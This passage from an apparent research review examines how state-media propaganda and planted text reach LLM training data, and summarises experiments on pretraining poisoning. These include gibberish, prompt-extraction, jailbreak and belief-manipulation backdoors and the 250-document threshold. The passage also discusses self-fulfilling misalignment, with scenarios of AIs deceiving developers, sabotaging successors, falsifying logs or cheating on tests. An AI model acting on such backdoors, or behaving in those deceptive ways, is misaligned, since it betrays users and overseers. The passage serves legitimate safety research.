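Other researchers have measured how much text from state media in general remains after filtering. Most state media outlets publish for human readers, so their pages aren't planted in the way an attacker's comments are. The measurements still show how much government-backed writing can reach a training set without any special effort to put it there.

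Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a public training set made by filtering Common Crawl, and its multilingual companion. They listed 1,183 web addresses belonging to state media, from the BBC to RT, and extracted every page from those sites, which yielded 118 million articles. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so this total includes repeat copies of articles that Common Crawl fetched more than once. Counting each article once would leave 58 million.

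State media made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Russian outlets, all government-controlled, account for 8.26 million English pages over the whole period. Even if half are repeats, the remainder would be about a hundred times the number of English-language Pravda pages that DFRLab found in the unfiltered archive. Openly Russian outlets are therefore probably a greater concern than Pravda as a source of Russian propaganda in English training data, at least for the years these counts cover.

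The mix of state media has changed more than its total. In 2013, 39% of the English state media pages came from outlets whose governments control what they publish. By 2025 it was 93%. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. Their source had just reclassified the American broadcaster that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled, but under the 2022 classification the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Much of the rise came after the middle of 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. The researchers attribute this drop to publishers blocking crawlers. A public broadcaster may have good reasons to withhold its reporting from AI companies, but doing so increases the share of the remaining state media pages that come from government-controlled outlets.

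State media supply a far larger share of the pages in small languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The share is 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because so much else is written in those languages. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, since independent public broadcasters supply all of the 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic.

### Copies under other names

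Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, so they missed copies of its articles on other sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, instead searched for documents that shared long runs of words with known state media articles. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open training set derived from Common Crawl. The known articles were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping.

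They found more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The others were on sites that a list of state media addresses wouldn't include. Taking 12% of 1.64% gives about 0.2%, the same share that Li and colleagues found for Chinese by counting addresses. The two teams used different training sets and definitions, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that counting by address can miss most of the state-written text.

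The Pravda network copies its articles from other sources, so a developer who blocked every Pravda address would still collect much of the same text from elsewhere. DFRLab's count of 40,000 pages is therefore a good measure of how much Common Crawl collected from the English-language Pravda site, but a poor measure of how much of this material Common Crawl contains in total.

### Text that a model can recite

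When a company doesn't publish its training set, outsiders can sometimes find out whether a text was in it by getting the model to reproduce the text. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. The model is now several generations old, but DFRLab chose it because few base models that large are public.

In one test, Llama completed a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article repeated a Russian falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Such a close match is very unlikely by chance, so the article or a copy of it was almost certainly in Llama's training data.

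DFRLab suggests that Llama memorised the article because Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. That may be only part of the reason, because Meta removes duplicates before training and could have reduced 17 identical copies to one. Other sites may have carried the article with different text around it, and such copies are harder to remove.

Llama also came close to reproducing a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab had traced press releases of this kind to Glassbridge sites. But companies usually send a press release to many sites, so Llama could have learned it from another site. Llama also gave the correct phone number and web address for a company whose announcement had appeared on the Glassbridge sites.

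Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, ran a site called Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of its text. DFRLab concludes that models don't necessarily train on archived pages. Meta's filters may have discarded these pages. But models can recite only a small part of their training data, so Llama may also have trained on the pages without memorising them. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

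This method could not properly test Pravda itself, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

Waight and colleagues tested memorisation on a larger scale. They picked 20-word phrases that were typical of Chinese state-coordinated media and rare elsewhere, gave several commercial models the first ten words, and checked whether they supplied the other ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably trained on some of the same material, although a phrase can reach a model through a foreign newspaper that quotes it.

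### DFRLab's conclusions about Pravda

DFRLab writes that language models' training data "has already been compromised". The RT article is good evidence for this claim if it means that at least one large model has trained on Russian state propaganda. But the article is little evidence about whether publishing articles in bulk for machines works. RT is a well-known broadcaster with a large human audience, and Li and colleagues found state-controlled media in English crawls from as far back as 2013, long before the Pravda network existed.

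DFRLab has evidence only that Common Crawl archived the Pravda network's pages. It cautions that this doesn't guarantee inclusion in any model's training data, and that Meta filters, deduplicates and scores its data before training. In the Doppelgänger case, 10,000 archived pages left no trace that DFRLab could detect, which is a reason to take these caveats seriously.

DFRLab also predicts that the concentration of propaganda in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it didn't ask any model about those subjects. The prediction is plausible, though not almost certain, for a data void such as the supposed laboratories, which few non-Russian outlets have written much about. It is much less plausible for the war in general, which newspapers around the world have covered extensively.

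Archiving, inclusion in a training set, memorisation and changes in a model's answers each need separate evidence. Llama can complete the RT article when given its first sentence, but its answer to a question about the laboratories might still be that the story is false, because it may well have trained on fact-checks of the same claim. Thousands of articles might also shift a model's answers towards an opinion without the model being able to reproduce any of them.

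The work on Chinese state media comes closest to following planted text all the way from training data to a model's answers. Besides finding the text in CulturaX and getting commercial models to complete its phrases, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a small open model, extra training on government-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models spoke more favourably of China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

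For commercial models, the effect of state-written text on their answers is still an inference. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for reasons unrelated to government scripts, and a model would learn from that writing too. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the combined results. Only the companies could test this directly, by training a second model without the state-written text and asking both models the same questions.

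## Training experiments with hostile text

Researchers can test the effects of hostile text by training one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with hostile material mixed in, then comparing their behaviour. Only an AI company could make the same kind of comparison with its own chatbot, by retraining it without a suspect source. These experiments can show that planted text caused a change, which counting pages in an archive can't do. But the researchers put the material straight into the training data, so they don't test whether it would get past a crawler or a filter.

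### Four attacks at a fixed share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether text planted in pretraining still affects a model after post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. They wrote it as conversations between a user and an assistant to influence the finished chatbot. A real attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks the speakers' turns, so the researchers used the formats of five other models.

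They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. The first three use a trigger.

- Denial of service makes the model answer with gibberish.
- Context extraction makes it repeat its prompt, which may contain a company's private instructions.
- Jailbreaking makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Belief manipulation makes it favour one product over another, or get a fact wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

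The researchers then post-trained every model on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. The denial-of-service attack survived almost intact. Poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger, and wrote as fluently as clean models when it was absent. The context extraction attack also survived, and in models with more than a billion weights, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten request did in clean models.

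The researchers tested belief manipulation with 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. They planted answers to 40 questions about each pair and kept another 10 questions for testing. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the opposite answer. After post-training, poisoned models favored the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

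Jailbreaking was the exception. In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues say that safety training overwrote the backdoor. In the version published in 2025, they instead say that the models had never reliably learned it. Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, but these models had trained on only about 5% of the usual data, and the trigger often made them ramble. The failed attack is therefore poor evidence that safety training removes backdoors.

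Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers tested smaller amounts of planted text only for the denial-of-service attack. The attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens. They did not find the same clear effect at 0.0001%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the training data. They calculate that well-timed Wikipedia edits alone could have reached roughly 0.27% of the training data for the original OLMo models, where Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the text. Wikipedia's share has since fallen, and in Dolma 3 the same edits would reach only about 0.004% of documents. That is well below 0.1% but still above the lowest rate at which poisoning worked.

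Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from their results whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain amount of planted text. Stating the threshold as a percentage makes the attack look harder as training sets grow, because the same percentage of a larger set is more text.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) aimed to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, so the larger models trained on far more text.

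The team planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the data. To vary the amount of ordinary text without changing the size of the model, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. This gave eight combinations of model and training set, and testing each with all three numbers of planted documents made 24 set-ups. They trained each set-up three times with different random choices, for a total of 72 models.

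Every planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The goal was again to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic says the team chose this goal partly because they could measure it in a base model at any point in training, whereas a backdoor that inserts faulty code, for example, can be measured only after further training.

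They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers improbable. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all n tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had the models continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Without the trigger it stayed below about 50. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text.

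The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by between 400 and 500 in the other three, according to Anthropic's charts. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of this table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success depended on planted documents making up the same share of the training data as they did for the smallest model.

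| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model learned the backdoor from less than a twentieth of the documents it would have needed if the requirement were a fixed percentage of the training data. In the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, perplexity began to rise after about 100 to 125 planted documents, whether the full set had 250 or 500, which helps explain why 100 were never enough.

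Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra ordinary text. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the amount of ordinary text also made little difference when model size was constant. In the 600-million-weight model, the attack began to work after roughly the same number of planted documents with half, normal and double the usual training data.

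Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the data, and someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. The point about access is fair, but the result still matters to attackers who can't guarantee inclusion. A bigger training set gives them more places to try without raising the number of successes they need.

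### What the number depends on

The figure of 250 comes from one kind of document and one behaviour, so Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy its developers had released from halfway through its training. The backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a subtler change than switching to gibberish, because the text still has to make sense.

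The researchers varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5% of the sequences. Success again depended mainly on how many planted sequences the model had trained on. They also started from three copies of the model that had finished about a quarter, half and nearly all of their training. All three learned the switch after about four batches of only planted text, so their earlier training on ordinary text did not protect them.

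Four batches contain about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. Souly and colleagues found that packing planted text into a few batches was inefficient. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a behaviour, however much planted text each update includes. If so, a single enormous page might work less well than Anthropic's remark suggests, unless the developer's software splits it and scatters the pieces.

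They then planted backdoors during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The number of planted examples needed hardly changed when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The team got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For all three dataset sizes, they needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to make that model switch to German more than 80% of the time.

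A formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the dependence is:

S = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here S is the success rate, n is the total number of examples and β (beta) is the number of planted ones. Each extra planted example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and S approaches 1 as the exponent approaches zero. Reaching a given success rate takes only about five more planted examples when n rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The formula's exact values are less reliable. It predicts 80% success with fewer than 40 planted examples, but the researchers needed more in practice, and they warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula.

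The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, affected the number of planted examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" as clean data grows only for a given behaviour and training method, and it could be different for a developer who trains differently.

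It is also unclear whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents or the number of tokens in them. All the planted documents in the pretraining experiment had the same average length, so both numbers rose together. The attack failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' threshold lay somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens, although their documents were probably much shorter, and *Winter Soldier* put its critical mass at about 120,000. These figures are close enough to suggest that tokens matter, though the methods differ too much for a strict comparison.

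This would make a large difference to someone planting comments. A comment like those Graf and colleagues used has about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain only about 12,000. An attacker who needed 420,000 tokens would have to get roughly 8,600 comments into the training set. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try more than six million pages instead of 190,000.

### Further training on clean text

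A backdoor has to last until people use the model. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, for at least another 1,700 updates, it gradually became less likely to switch to German. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the data, but three mixtures were too few to reveal a pattern. At first the model also sometimes reacted to strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training largely stopped this, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

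Tests of general ability would not have revealed the poisoning either. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests.

The researchers then gave Pythia a simplified version of post-training. Switching to German stood in for harmful behaviour and answering in English for safe behaviour, so they trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

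Differences in the post-training data may explain why this result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor survived post-training. The English answers taught Pythia the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, whereas the ordinary helpful conversations that Zhang and colleagues used had nothing to do with strings that cause gibberish. A developer can train against misbehaviour they expect, such as complying with harmful requests, without knowing the trigger. They are less likely to include examples that counteract a behaviour they haven't thought of.

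Model size may also matter. Souly and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning after pretraining, so it's unclear whether the same is true of backdoors that come from web data.

### Planted opinions about brands

Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation with text written to look like public comments. They used three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured the first company, giving reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 of these and kept the other 20 for testing.

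They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Then they trained the models on clean example conversations, a step called instruction tuning. For each test answer, they checked whether the model gave it a higher probability than the same answer with the company names swapped. Clean models preferred the first company between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate.

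| Weights | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

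In the largest base model, planting text at a rate of 0.001% raised the preference for the planted brand by 11.2 points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. After instruction tuning, the difference from a clean model was only 2.3 points, which could be chance with 20 test questions for each pair of companies. In the two largest models, tuning removed most of the effect even when the researchers had planted a hundred times as much text.

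The effect in base models also levelled off. At 0.1%, the largest model's training data contained about 52 million planted tokens, but the model still favoured the other company in more than a quarter of the tests. A gibberish backdoor can work nearly every time with less than a hundredth as many tokens.

The planted texts in this comparison had labels for the user and the assistant, which a filter could easily spot. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues also tried a plainer question-and-answer format and one with no labels. The largest base model shifted by 19.3 points with the question-and-answer format and 18.2 with the unlabelled one, about the same as with the original format. After instruction tuning, the question-and-answer version still added 2.2 points, but the unlabelled version had no measurable effect in the two largest models. The effect of text that looks like conversation may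 last slightly better because the finished assistant also works in conversations, though the differences are too small to establish this.

The beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights. They used 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million each if divided evenly. Graf and colleagues used 52 million for a single pair of companies in their largest model at the highest rate, so the amount of planted text probably doesn't explain the difference in results. The two teams used different conversations for post-training, which may explain it, but neither tried the other's.

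### Share or amount for beliefs

Graf and colleagues set the planted text as a percentage of the training data, so their larger models trained on more of it. At a rate of 0.001%, the planted text grew from about 26,000 tokens for the smallest base model to 520,000 for the largest, and its effect grew from 3.0 points to 11.2. The number of planted tokens could therefore matter for beliefs too.

Some comparisons in the table support this. The smallest model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% trained on nearly the same amount of planted text, roughly 260,000 and 280,000 tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, even though the larger model had trained on eleven times as much ordinary text. Other comparisons support it less. About 600,000 planted tokens shifted the preferences of the 150-million-weight model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted those of the largest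 model by 11.2.

In these comparisons, both the model and the amount of ordinary text change. If larger models learn more from each planted text, that could hide some of the effect of diluting it with ordinary text. A fair test would keep the model and the planted text the same and vary only the amount of ordinary text, as Souly and colleagues did for their backdoor.

The test questions also closely resembled the planted answers, which appeared many times in training. At 0.001% in the largest model, the 40 texts would each have appeared around 250 times. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prefer one brand in sentences of a familiar form, but not that it would recommend a Citroën to someone who describes their family, budget and daily drive.

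### Medical falsehoods

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a popular open training set. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Eric Oermann, the NYU Langone neurosurgeon whose team did the research, told the hospital that models are vulnerable because they rely heavily on unverified data.

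In a supplement, Alber and colleagues count how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Most of the medical terms come from research papers and abstracts on PubMed, which outsiders can't edit as they could post a comment elsewhere. A lie about a common treatment for depression would therefore compete with a large research literature, while one about a rarely mentioned medicine might compete with only a few correct pages, and fewer users would notice a wrong answer.

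### Why 250 documents is not the price of an opinion

A backdoor differs from an ordinary belief mainly in that no other training text contradicts it, because the trigger appears only in the planted documents. Later training can still weaken the link between the trigger and the planted response by changing the weights for other reasons, but it doesn't teach the model a different response.

People disagree about Citroën and Renault all over the web, in reviews, forums and breakdown statistics. Suppose a pages favour Citroën, b pages favour Renault, and an attacker plants k pages for Citroën. A model that simply reproduced the balance of its training data would favour Citroën with probability

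(a + k) / (a + b + k)

If a training set contains 25,000 pages on each side of a question, planting 250 pages for one side raises that side's share from 50% to 50.2%. Raising it to 60% takes 12,500 planted pages, or 125,000 if the training set is ten times as large with the same mix of opinions. A trigger appears in no other pages, so the planted pages make up all of the pages containing it, however large the training set is.

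The formula is too simple for real models. It implies that one document is enough for a backdoor, but 100 were too few in the experiments, because a model needs repeated examples to learn even an uncontested pattern. A model may also give more weight to text that resembles the question. This could explain why Graf and colleagues' base models shifted as much as they did, since sentences that directly compare two car makers are much rarer than pages about cars. The argument from competing text is plausible, but none of these teams tested it directly by changing the amount of contrary text while keeping the planted text the same.

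The number of planted texts needed to give a model a belief probably depends more on the subject than on the size of the model. The figure of 250 documents does not apply to changing a model's opinions in general, but it may be closer to the truth for a data void, such as a new product, an obscure medicine or a small village, where a few hundred pages could be most of what exists.

One advantage of planting beliefs is that they don't depend on exact wording. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite planted documents in the style of Wikipedia, as some developers do with web text. The gibberish attack survived in about 1% of the documents and the brand claims in 65%.

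### Untested conditions

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times that size, and 250 poisoned documents would make up roughly one in 14 million of its tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant while training data grew about twentyfold, so it could plausibly stay that way for another factor of 20. But extrapolating to the largest commercial models is a guess, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how far the trend continues.

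Developers may also train a model on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Souly and colleagues went up to 40, and only in their two smaller models. A 13-billion-weight model trained on a mix the size of Olmo 3's would have about 456. Since clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, a much longer run might weaken others. However, a real attacker's documents would be spread through the whole run and keep reinforcing the behaviour.

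None of the teams put its pretrained models through full modern post-training. Zhang and colleagues came closest, training on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Graf and colleagues used only example conversations, and Souly and colleagues' German questions were a deliberately simple substitute. Commercial developers also use long runs of reinforcement learning, which could erase a planted behaviour or leave it untouched because the trigger never comes up. Souly and colleagues said in October 2025 that they had not demonstrated a complete attack, from planting text to controlling a finished assistant.

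Researchers know less about whether poisoning can teach a model more dangerous behaviours. Gibberish is easy to learn and does limited damage. An attacker might prefer a model that writes insecure code or takes harmful actions as an agent, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether such complex behaviours need more planted documents. The Llama experiment shows that a capable model can learn a jailbreak from a small number of fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues found that learning one from web pages during pretraining is harder, because the model must also learn how to hold the conversation from the same planted text.

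No team published hostile text on the live web and tracked it through to a trained model. The evidence therefore comes from two separate sets of experiments, one on whether planted text survives filtering and the other on how it affects a model once it is in the training data.

Developers could test these findings together more safely than outsiders could. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones still work at the end. This would test whether the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs stays nearly constant at full scale and after real post-training, with a trigger the company already knows.

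## Training experiments with text meant to improve models

Safety researchers use the same method to test text meant to improve models' behavior. Good behavior is harder to measure than gibberish, because a model can answer test questions correctly and still misbehave when given a task.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

An AI is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it, for example by lying to them so that they won't replace it. The web contains a lot of text about such AIs, from science fiction to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, training on this text helps cause the behaviour it describes. A base model learns to predict what all kinds of characters do, including AIs. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like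 the AIs in its training text.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued for this in a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The misalignment data in the title isn't data poisoning in the usual sense, since most of the novelists and researchers who wrote it weren't thinking about influencing a model.

The hypothesis is about how models behave as well as what they know. A model could learn that fictional AIs betray people without becoming more likely to do so itself, just as someone can learn about arsenic from murder mysteries without becoming more likely to poison anyone.

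### Pretraining with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Most of them work at Geodesic Research, the group that tested Silverbook's stories. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI.

The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or showed an intelligent non-human character, such as HAL 9000, in a bad light. They replaced the removed documents, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, with repeats of other text. They trained two more models on the ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which were about AIs that behave well for one model and AIs that behave badly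 for the other.

The team scored the models on 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The misaligned option is always tempting because it would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from blog posts, essays and podcasts on AI safety (the "article" questions) and the other 1,503 from an AI safety textbook.

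For each article question, other language models wrote roughly 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included mock research papers, news reports and film plots. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end of training, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. For the last column, the researchers told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

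| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Bad conduct added in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| Bad conduct added after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 46 | 43 |
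| Good conduct added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Good conduct added in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Good conduct added after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

A model that answered at random would give the misaligned answer half the time. The ordinary model did so 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so the rise to 51% when the team added bad examples throughout training is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The models that trained on the bad examples late provide better evidence, because their rates of 67% and 74% are well above chance and also rose on the textbook questions.

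Removing text about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, which suggests ordinary web text does some harm. But the blocklist removed almost everything about AI, including friendly and neutral text, so the result doesn't show that stories about evil AI were responsible. After post-training, the difference shrank to four to six percentage points.

Good examples had a much larger effect, cutting the base model's rate from 45% to 9%, and most of the improvement survived post-training. Tice and colleagues therefore recommend adding good examples over trying to remove every bad one. Many of their good documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, whereas removing most text about AI left almost nothing in the training data about AIs facing such a choice.

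### When to add the documents

The late models trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of what the others had, yet their answers as base models changed more. The effect of the text may have had less time to fade. Post-training then undid more of the improvement in the late models than in the others. The rate for the model that trained on good examples after midtraining rose from 1% to 15%, which was about the same as the rate for the model that had trained on them throughout.

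Tice and colleagues think post-training made these models worse because its safety examples were about a different problem. Those examples taught the models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests from users, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

After post-training with the instruction, the model that trained on bad examples throughout gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This result is harder to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that misconduct is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. If so, adding the same documents late should also have helped, but the models trained that way remained worse than the ordinary one.

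### How much the scores mean

The synthetic documents closely resemble the test. Even the textbook questions concern an AI in a high-stakes dilemma, and during midtraining all the models practised multiple-choice questions. On a separate personality test, the good examples had little effect on broad traits such as agreeableness. They lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between models.

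Other developers' models did about as well without these documents. With the same instruction, Olmo 2 7B gave misaligned answers 8% of the time and Olmo 3 7B 13%, compared with 9% for the best models in the table that had trained on unfiltered data. The Olmo models differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model can score low without training on stories about good AIs.

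The team's budget allowed only one training run per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In an early draft, the researchers reported that post-trained models moved back towards the behaviour of their base models when training continued on unrelated material. They later repeated the test with roughly a hundred times as much material, did not find the pattern again, and concluded that it had been noise.

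The models were also too weak for realistic tests, in which an AI uses tools or works on a long task. A model that picks the honest option from a list might still cheat on a programming task.

### Silverbook's stories

Silverbook's project, Hyperstition AI, supplied stories for two of the training mixes. One collection had 5,219 rewritten public-domain stories with a kind AI companion (about 881 million tokens). The other had 28,872 stories about the invented benevolent beings (about 346 million tokens). Tice and colleagues added each collection to the midtraining of a model whose data had almost no other text about AI.

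Silverbook called the first result for the benevolent beings mildly positive, but the paper reports the story experiments as negative. Both descriptions are fair, because the model did better than the ordinary one when the researchers told it that it was one of the beings, but both collections did much worse than the synthetic documents based on the test questions. The ordinary model had trained on unfiltered data, so filtering may explain some of the improvement.

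The stories may have performed poorly for several reasons. Most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters, while the synthetic documents are almost entirely about how the AI decides what to do. The stories also describe everyday kindness, and a small model may not be able to apply that to a question about sabotaging its successor. The simplest explanation is that only the synthetic documents resembled the test. Tice and colleagues suggest using the synthetic documents' source material to write stories about the beings, which would make the comparison fairer.

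### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested the same documents on a stronger model. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount of text about badly behaved AI. The third skipped this stage.

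The team then trained all three versions to reason through mathematics, programming and other problems, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. It left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect. The three versions ended up about equally capable.

On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the version trained on good examples did best and the version trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three versions did much better than the original models.

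The order did not hold across seven tests of chat behaviour, which covered deception, harmful advice, willingness to sabotage human oversight and similar problems. The version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad examples did about equally well on five of them. The good examples led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, while the bad examples did so on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both versions did at least as well on every chat test as the version trained without the documents.

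The team also gave the models longer tasks in which they could secretly break rules, and programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The version with good examples was the most honest in a test of whether models would falsify logs, and the least honest in one about checking long documents. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across all these tasks.

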